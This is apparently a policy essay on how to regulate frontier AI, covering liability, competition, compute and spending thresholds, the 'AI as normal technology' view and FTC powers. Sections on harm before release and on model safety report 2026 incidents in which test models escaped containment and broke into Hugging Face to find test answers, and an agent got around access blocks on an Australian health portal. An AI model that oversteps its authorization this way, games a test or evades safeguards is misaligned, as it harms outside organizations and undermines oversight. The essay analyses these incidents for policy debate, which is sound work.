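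Liability deters only up to a point, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion takes a risk with a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected cost to society is $50 billion. The developer would be bankrupt after paying the first trillion, so its own expected cost is only $10 billion. A $20 billion precaution that removed the risk would benefit society but leave the developer's shareholders worse off.

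The gap opens only when the possible loss exceeds the company's value:

| Possible loss, at a 1% chance | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a $1 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion |

In the first two rows, liability gives the company the right incentive if courts always make it pay. Courts may not, because victims have to show who caused the harm and how. If victims had only a one-in-four chance of winning, the company's expected cost in the third row would fall to $2.5 billion.

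Digital accidents have bankrupted companies before. In 2024 the Australian prescription service MediSecure disclosed a cyberattack that exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, and the breach eventually forced it into administration, a form of insolvency, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An insolvent company has little money left to compensate anyone.

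Defenders of liability reply that governments could require developers to carry insurance, as nuclear law does for reactor operators, and that insurers would charge careless developers more. Courts could also award extra damages for small accidents that nearly became large ones, so that a company would pay for its risk-taking while it still had money. Executives also have personal reasons to avoid a catastrophe, such as the risk of prison or death. All of this would narrow the gap, but insurers have limited funds too, somebody would have to estimate the 1 percent without any past catastrophes to go on, and no amount of money can undo mass death.

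A developer worth $1 billion that took the same $5 trillion risk would expect to lose $10 million, a thousandth of what the trillion-dollar company would. So if a small company could build a dangerous model, liability would deter it less than it would a large one, yet proposals that cover only the largest companies would leave it out.

### Premise 3: harm before release

Until 2026 the idea that a model could do damage before its release was mostly theoretical. In July of that year OpenAI reduced some safeguards while testing how well its models could hack. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had never intended to release.

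The intrusion lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model that later failed every attempt at AISI's network. The prototype may have done the harder work at Hugging Face, but a model's failure in a laboratory test evidently does not guarantee that it will be harmless elsewhere.

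A second case began earlier but became public later. In another internal test, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It first gained access on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in August. On September 10, 84 days after the first access, it notified the responsible agency by writing to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The government's own systems had not detected the breach. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems without authorization, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's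 Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports.

A rule that takes effect when a company releases a product would have covered neither case. Neither victim was involved as an OpenAI customer, and one of the models at Hugging Face would never have become a product. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that thieves can also take a model before its release. The developer would have no control over a stolen copy, and the thieves could try to strip out its safeguards.

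Some laws, however, apply even when there is no product to sell. In Australia, intruding into computers is a crime, and a victim of careless testing can sue. But such laws assume a human intruder. The Record reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and it is uncertain who, if anyone, committed an offense when an agent did something no person had asked it to do. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an Australian task force is considering whether anyone broke the law and whether the law is fit for purpose.

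A more uncomfortable objection is that testing caused both incidents. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had weakened the safeguards to learn how dangerous the models were, and many proposed laws would require every frontier developer to do the same. More compulsory tests would create more chances for a model to escape, unless the law also set standards for containing it. The two cases are good evidence that harm can begin before release, but because the damage was slight, they provide little evidence about whether catastrophic harm would also begin then.

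### Premise 4: competition between developers

Careful testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Imagine two developers that would each like three more months to examine a new model. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each may release early even though both would prefer that both waited. A binding rule would let them both wait without losing ground to each other, which explains why a company might sincerely ask the government to regulate it.

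Developers describe their situation in similar terms. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI asked for mechanisms "to reduce race dynamics". After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI tightened its internal controls and acknowledged that this slowed its research. According to The Free Press Journal, several American AI executives, including Altman, have called for the whole industry to slow down. These appeals are weaker evidence than they seem, because executives can make them without giving anything up, and a large company may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more. Altman's change of mind between 2023 and 2025 about prior government approval is another reason for caution.

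Developers' conduct provides mixed evidence. OpenAI accepted slower research and took the prototype out of use. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview at some commercial cost, though for less than three months. AISI's testers needed longer to defeat protections even as developers were racing one another, perhaps because business customers prefer a secure supplier. Competition evidently makes restraint harder but not impossible. The premise requires only that developers will restrain themselves less than the public would want, and the earlier example of the $20 billion precaution gives a reason to expect this even from a company with no rivals.

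If competition is the problem, a national rule may not solve it. American developers bound by a three-month wait could lose customers to Chinese developers who were not. This is why OpenAI's founders proposed an international authority in 2023, with voluntary commitments and national rules as steps towards it.

### Premise 5: the cost to everyone else

The promise that only a few companies would bear the burden has made it easier to win support for frontier rules. Sexton's list of frontier models, for example, had only seven entries. Anderljung and colleagues describe their target as a small set of resource-intensive projects and regard the open release of most other models as a public good. Under such rules, a university laboratory or a company that builds a chatbot for dentists would be unaffected.

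This is true on the day a law takes effect, but the number of capable models grows. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fortyfold a year. If that rate continued, the median run against AISI's test network, which cost $168 in 2026, would cost about $4 a year later. AISI thinks open-weight models may have comparable hacking ability in 2027.

If legislators keep the threshold at a fixed level of ability, it covers more developers every year, and the burden does not stay small as promised. If they raise it with the frontier, the number of companies stays small, but the law stops covering abilities it treated as dangerous a year before. A moving threshold could still help by giving the owners of hospitals and power stations a year to repair their systems before an ability becomes common. That delay helps with software flaws, which owners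 can fix, but less with biology, because a population cannot remove its vulnerability to a new pathogen in the same way.

Frontier rules also burden users, so the number of regulated companies is a poor measure of the burden. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, most organizations had to protect their software without it. If a review delays a model by three months, defenders go without its help for that time, and so do attackers, unless they have a stolen copy or a comparable foreign model. The total burden may well be small relative to a catastrophe.

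### Capability as a proxy for harm

A rule based on capability can also target the wrong models. A nudify app does grave harm with a weak old model, while a company might use the most capable model for a year to repair databases without hurting anyone. Whether an ability leads to harm depends on who has access to it, what they want, which safeguards are in place and how well potential victims have protected themselves. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, have the same underlying capability but different safeguards and customers. The attackers whom the NCSC observed in late 2026 mostly relied on cheap open models or illegally resold access. Strict rules for new frontier models would have done little to stop those using the cheap models.

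Even advocates of frontier rules do not try to cover every dangerous model. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers used it to search for poisons. They exclude such narrow systems from their definition of frontier AI. Someone who builds a model to find poisons knows its purpose, so narrower laws can address it and a court can more easily assign blame. They argue that general models need different treatment because developers may not know what their models can do.

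Capability is therefore a proxy for possible harm, and legislators who use it will regulate some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Many good laws also rely on imperfect proxies. Most drivers slightly over the alcohol limit get home safely, and some sober drivers kill people, but the police can measure alcohol before an accident happens. Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating models that *could* be dangerous for a similar reason. Many of the duties they proposed, such as risk assessment, have to apply before anyone knows whether a model has a dangerous ability.

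How much error is tolerable depends on what the rule requires. If a capable model turns out to be harmless, a compulsory test will have delayed its developer by some weeks and cost some money. A ban would have prevented its users from doing anything with it, including finding flaws in their own software before attackers did. High capability is therefore a much stronger reason to test a model than to ban it.

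## The case for treating frontier AI as ordinary technology

Opponents of special rules for frontier AI can still accept that the technology carries risks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect criminals to use it for hacking and think bioterrorists will probably find some use for it too. But they oppose licensing models or banning their release, and want governments instead to make hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack. They set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and applied it to proposals for strict control in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), both essays for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

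Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades and under human control. They argue that a new model has little economic effect until companies build products with it and reorganize their work. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit from it. Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, however, since a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. For misuse, they argue instead that defenders can use the same tools and that society can prepare.

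Narayanan and Kapoor still support regulation. They want transparency requirements, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and safety rules for each industry, whereas libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would largely confine governments to enforcing existing laws. They think such rules can keep competition from leading companies to neglect safety. Steamboat operators and meatpackers neglected it while other people bore the costs of accidents, until regulation shifted those costs to the companies. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, partly because Cruise lost its license to operate cars. That license regulated a use of AI rather than a model.

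### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor define extraordinary interventions by three features, each a matter of degree. These interventions restrict activity because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred. They limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, as when a company may not release a tool because a stranger might misuse it. They also bypass normal lawmaking, for example through emergency declarations. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

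They rank an executive order on voluntary pre-release evaluations, which was only a rumor when they wrote in May 2026, as relatively mild, and American export controls on chips as modest. Licensing and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much further along the scale. Applied to some possible measures, the criteria give roughly these results:

| Measure | Rests on anticipated harm | Restricts people not responsible | Bypasses lawmaking |
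|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order requiring a license for every new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing law that a legislature passes after debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law requiring developers to contain hacking tests | Partly, since tests have already gone wrong | No | No |
| Public money for hospital cybersecurity | Yes, but it restricts nobody | No | No |

The third row matters because, after the break-ins of 2026, a developer can no longer always blame others for misusing its tool. By this definition, a duty to keep tests contained is fairly ordinary, even though it would apply only to companies that build powerful models.

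### The danger to a liberal democracy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures partly on principle. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they include estimates of catastrophic AI risk among these beliefs. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

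Supporters of strict rules can use the same principle. A government that allows the release of a dangerous model exposes people to a risk because it believes the model is safe enough, and those people can reasonably reject that belief too. The principle favors inaction only if restricting a company is worse than leaving a bystander unprotected. Liberals often think restricting the company is worse, but they make exceptions for explosives and infectious diseases.

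Narayanan and Kapoor also object to where restrictions lead. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and they think well-funded rivals can match the leading models within months. A government intent on keeping an ability out of circulation would therefore have to control open-weight models, then paid online access to capable models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where the controls would stop. They also fear a permanent expansion of the state's power over what people may build and publish, because AI will not be the last powerful digital technology.

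American history gives their argument some support. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These cases show that governments can overreact to dual-use software, but encryption, which hides messages, is a limited guide to a tool that can break into networks by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that Americans have accepted new state powers at other times, as when dynamite terrorism led to more FBI surveillance.

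Restriction might also create dangers. If only a few companies are allowed to offer powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones and share their flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

### Resilience: the example of a hospital

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Suppose a hospital's patient-record software has a serious flaw that nobody has noticed. Under a policy of resilience, a public program might pay outside experts a reward, known as a bug bounty, for finding it, or help the hospital use AI to attack its own network as a test. The software's maker then writes a patch, and the hospital installs it. The hospital also keeps its drug pumps on a separate network and copies of its records elsewhere, so that doctors can keep working if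 an intruder gets in before the flaw is fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor want to extend bug bounties and AI-assisted security tests well beyond technology companies.

Restricting the model would leave the flaw in place. It would stop attackers who needed that model, but not those who found the flaw themselves or used a free model a few months later. It could also deprive the software's maker of the best tool for finding the flaw.

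Fuzzers are a precedent for this approach. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and they have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. They are free to download, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders know their own systems better and have more access to them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful. In the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they think government action might have reduced the damage.

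How well resilience works depends on timing. Imagine that a restricted model finds the hospital's flaw today, that the patch takes 30 days to write and that the hospital takes another 90 to install it. If attackers get a comparable model after 180 days, the hospital finishes with 60 days to spare, but if they get one after 90, it is vulnerable for 30 days. A temporary restriction gives defenders time, but they need resilience to make use of it. An article in Lawfare, written soon after a 2023 executive order on AI, recommended that developers use flaw-finding systems to repair software before hackers can get such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access for defenders can help, but they object to treating restriction as the main defense because it fails completely once someone gets around it.

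They also acknowledge that governments have invested little in resilience, and they describe the American record as underwhelming. Resilience, they explain, requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and schools to act, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with one signature. This weakens their case somewhat, because a policy that governments carry out badly may protect people less than a cruder one they can enforce.

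### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model nobody can misuse is about as achievable as a computer nobody can use for bad things.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a persuasive email. A marketing manager and a fraudster can give a model the same request, for a friendly message that will get an employee to click on a link. The model can't distinguish between them because the harm comes from what the fraudster does before and after the request, such as collecting details about the victim, setting up a fake login page and using the stolen password. If the developer trains the model to refuse, it loses the marketing manager as a customer, and the fraudster can split the job into innocent-looking pieces. They would rely instead on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which also work against messages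 that people write themselves.

A separate essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a similar point about disasters. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood control system around New Orleans, but weakened public services had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. New Orleans still needs good levees, however, because it lies below sea level. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) makes a comparable argument in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. It says that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or the setting, so it is a mistake to rule out either in advance.

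The claim is harder to defend when an agent acts on its own during testing. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved no malicious user and no customer whose use of the model a law could have regulated. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the safety failure still lay outside the model, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and its test environment failed to contain the model. That is fair, but how strong a test environment must be depends on what the model inside it can do. A model that could not hack would have been safe in the same environment. So even if safety depends on the whole arrangement, a regulator may need to know the model's abilities to judge whether the arrangement is adequate, and only the developer can change the arrangement.

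FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejects the idea that such agents "break loose" with desires of their own. According to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he said that records of the incidents showed the systems following instructions, and suggested that the developers who gave those instructions would be liable. An agent can follow an instruction by a method that nobody chose, as apparently happened at Hugging Face. That may make little difference to liability, but it matters a great deal for prevention, because avoiding harmful instructions is not enough to prevent harm.

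### What the FTC can already do

Ferguson has argued that the United States should use its existing laws before writing new ones. In the summer of 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, and it confirmed the investigation on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The investigation also covers the evaluator METR. On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports. By early November the FTC had accused neither company of breaking the law, but Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation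 could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

The legal basis is a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices (FTC, 2025). A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The FTC can ask a court to stop a company it believes is about to violate the law, so it does not always have to wait for harm. If a developer advertises strict controls on its agents and doesn't maintain them, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks the agency could enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September 2026 in much the same way.

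These powers are much more limited than frontier regulation. The general ban does not require developers to show anyone a model before release. The law protects consumers, and neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government was acting as OpenAI's customer, so the FTC would have to connect the break-ins to some injury to consumers or to a misleading promise. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It must first obtain an order and then show that the company broke it, or rely on a more specific rule. Compensating victims is also difficult. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the FTC had stopped the conduct in a case involving intimate images but could not recover what would have been millions of dollars for the victims (*FTC Oversight Hearing*, 2026).

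The FTC could write a specific rule for AI agents, but it would first need reason to believe that the harmful practice was prevalent. It could easily show this for fake reviews, but doing so would be almost impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. The procedure is also slow because it requires two notices, public comment and economic analysis, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* explains.

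Relying on ordinary law still leaves officials discretion over AI, so much also depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 Ferguson opposed penalizing Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a developer should not answer for what others might do with a general tool. Under his leadership, the FTC later canceled its order against Rytr. By the autumn of 2026 he was pursuing developers over what their own agents had done. The two positions are consistent, and they closely match Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between people who cause harm and people who make tools. But officials can also use broad wording for other aims. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC proposed in July 2026 to treat it as potentially deceptive for AI companies to distort their systems' answers for undisclosed purposes.

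### The premises against the record to December 2026

The evidence for slow diffusion was good when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025. Forty percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to average economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent. Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in their AI governance essay *Radical Optionality* that engineers at some frontier laboratories say AI writes a significant majority of the code for the next generation of systems. Adoption can therefore be slow in hospitals and law firms but fast in the one industry that determines how capable models become.

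The 2025 essay also warned against inferring real-world usefulness from test results such as GPT-4's high score on the bar exam. That warning applies less to the models of late 2026, which have solved open problems in physics and built working software over several days. The essay did say that its economic argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because companies would still need time to use them. Its argument about risk is easier to challenge, because it assumes that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than while companies develop it. The break-ins of 2026 are counterexamples to that assumption, though they did little damage.

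Narayanan and Kapoor also assumed that organizations give a system important responsibilities only after it has behaved well in less important ones. They imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and steals them, and predicted that its owners would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did take its prototype out of use after the Hugging Face intrusion. But nobody had given the prototype access to Hugging Face's systems, and an outside company had dealt with the intrusion before OpenAI acted.

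The claim that restrictions gain only months has held up fairly well, judging by how briefly Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and by AISI's forecast that open-weight models may catch up in 2027. But a few months can still be valuable. If hacking ability doubles every four months, a model six months behind has only about a third of the leading model's ability, though it will reach any fixed level of danger just six months later.

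The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Early access to Mythos Preview helped organizations find flaws in their own systems, and Hugging Face stopped its intruder, but the Australian government missed the agent in its Medicare portal. AI seems to help defenders who have skilled staff, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say schools, hospitals and small government agencies are most at risk.

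### When resilience is too slow, or no defense exists

Critics of the resilience approach worry most that it will take too long. A hospital may replace its equipment only once in ten years, and training enough security staff for every school district could take nearly as long. If attackers' tools become several times better in a year, money for resilience may come too late to prevent the attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is a reason to start immediately, and that a restriction of a few months would not last long enough either. Both points are sound, but together they imply that for a time neither policy would protect a poorly defended hospital very well.

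Some threats, such as a new pathogen, may have no defense as complete as a software patch. To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. An attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill as well as information, so these checks could stop an attack regardless of how the attacker learned the method. But they resemble the restrictions on models that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. Screening burdens suppliers and honest scientists because of what someone else might do, and it relies on a few checkpoints that a determined attacker might avoid. Screening may still be worthwhile, and the same reasoning could justify some controls on models.

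Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, the middle of the range of possible futures, while the argument for strict frontier rules is mostly about the worst few percent. A forecast of the median can be correct and still provide little information about those cases. Most houses never burn down, but their owners still insure them against fire. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of the worst cases, and that drastic precautions could make other dangers worse. They concede that some measures they favor, such as open model releases, might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

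### Radical optionality as a middle position

Being ready to change course is the whole aim of "radical optionality", the strategy that Winter and Bullock propose in their essay for the Institute for Law & AI. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the staff, information and legal authority to regulate competently if it becomes necessary. The argument has four assumptions:

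1. AI could bring about a change at least as great as the industrial revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology so important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock also use the last assumption to answer people who would wait for proof of danger. If governments wait until the danger is unmistakable to hire experts and set up secure channels for information, they will probably be too late, and may then regulate clumsily and harshly. Winter and Bullock are equally critical of strict rules now, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology and find it hard to undo regulation.

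Their immediate proposals would place a light burden on companies. Developers would report safety information to the government. A proposed federal rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to do this by email every few months. Independent audits would follow. Employees who disclosed serious dangers would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. The government would expand its testing body, CAISI, which has roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. It could also recruit a reserve of private experts for emergencies.

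The word "radical" refers to the effort. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, since even a 5 percent chance of improving such a large transition would justify the money. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities, but they object most strongly when governments use them to restrict people's freedom, which is a more serious wrong than wasting public funds. The two pairs agree on most of the early steps, including transparency, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government.

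One objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their program because of this concern. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They admit that similar powers could be essential in a real emergency, and they rely on legislative oversight and narrow powers to limit abuse.

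A harder problem is deciding when preparation should give way to action. People reading the same reports could disagree about whether that time has come, depending on whether they give more weight to AISI's hacking results or to the lack of catastrophic damage. Governments also can't count on a drastic measure that the legislature would have to pass in a crisis. Congress, for example, enacted only 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules, which a legislature passes in advance and which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Such a rule could save months, but its drafters would have to specify beforehand what event or measured level of ability should trigger it.

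## Where the line between ordinary and frontier AI can be drawn

Frontier AI laws already use triggers like this because each law has to define whom it covers. Legislators have mostly based these triggers on the computation used to develop a model or the money its developer earns or spends. In June 2026 the US government added a third basis, the model's results in tests of a dangerous ability.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires state officials to review its definitions every year. They must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are useful for judging thresholds in general. A good threshold should also separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but this aim often conflicts with the others.

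### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute in advance with a short formula, C ≈ 6ND. C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

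C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

The example model is well above the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP but has only about a third of the compute needed to reach California's line of 10^26. The developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach that line. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. As Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The EU starts to count a model as general-purpose at a lower line, 10^23 FLOP, but excludes purely specialized systems such as weather forecasters, according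 to the German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

New York and Illinois have adopted California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute. The figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point. Supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that used the same figure, mostly defended it as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

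Legislators chose compute largely because it is practical. A developer knows how much it plans to use before training starts, so duties can apply from the first day, and measuring it does not require anyone to judge the model. Compute also correlates with performance on standard tests.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify, because many developers do not publish it. Epoch AI then has to estimate it from other evidence, such as the model's test scores. When Epoch tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate wrongly put the model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

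A regulator who could demand a company's records would do better but would still have to decide what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, about training text generated by another model and about runs that fail and restart from a saved copy. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training text and then 8 × 10^25 to train a model on it. The model is above California's threshold if the compute used to generate the text counts, and below it if not. Companies would have a reason to prefer whichever answer kept them under the threshold.

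### Why similar compute can mean different abilities

As researchers find better algorithms, developers need less compute to reach a given ability. A compute threshold set where dangerous hacking ability begins may therefore be too high a few years later.

A figure recorded during training also cannot include the computing power that a customer, or an attacker, will later spend on a problem. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained o1-mini and its successors with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put them below even the European line.

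Distillation is a third weakness. A developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and reproduce much of its behavior with a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 5 × 10^24, the small model falls below both thresholds. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado notes that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision with California's wording. California's SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run and for the developer's later changes to the same model, but does not clearly cover a separate model trained on that model's outputs.

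A compute threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's list of models that probably exceed 10^25 FLOP includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. A rule based on compute alone would treat them like a model that can break into company networks. California's law covers a model only if it also has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, which probably excludes a tool that only makes videos.

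### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and the institute could not rule out another 22. It estimated that only two of the 33 exceeded 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and its range extends below California's 10^26 threshold. The largest training run that Epoch AI has since identified is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

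The best public figures for late 2026 are projections, because developers disclose too little for a full count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A model counts as notable if, for instance, it is highly cited or among the best of its time. The estimate for 2027 ranges from 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

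One company often has several models, so the number of regulated developers will grow more slowly than the number of models. In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A regulator can manage that number, but it is already several times the handful of developers people usually think of when they discuss frontier AI.

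### Spending and revenue

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a $1 billion test based on a developer's research spending, regardless of the properties of its individual models. The test counts either spending in the previous calendar year or planned spending in the current one. Including planned spending covers new, well-funded companies that would otherwise escape the rules during their first year of large-scale training.

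Besides the comparison with banks, they give practical reasons for this approach. The leading companies change less often than their models, and a legislator can follow a budget more easily than a training method. A high spending threshold also exempts startups. Officials also don't have to decide when a model counts as new, which is hard because developers often build one by modifying or combining others. A rule that applied to each new model might require a report after every small adjustment, or miss a large change that the developer called an update. A company-wide rule can require regular reports on whatever the company has built.

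Some risks also come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model trained on unpublished data on pathogens. Neither may seem alarming when tested separately, but the agent could get dangerous information from the weaker model. A regulator who examined the whole company would be more likely to notice this risk.

A developer could try to evade a spending test by dividing its budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be conspicuous in so small an industry. SB 53 likewise adds affiliated companies' revenue to the developer's own.

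Most actual laws and bills combine a test for the model with a test for the company:

| Law or proposal | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | General-purpose; presumed risky above 10^25 FLOP | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 (in force) | General; above 10^26 FLOP | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature, after yearly advice |
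| FRONTIER Act (bill) | General; above 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion | Commerce Department, upward only |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | More than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | At least $500 million in yearly revenue from the system, which it must offer to others | Department of Homeland Security, yearly |
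| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Above 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | A government agency, after yearly review |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan (proposal) | None | More than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Not specified |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Result of classified hacking tests | None published | Director of the National Security Agency |

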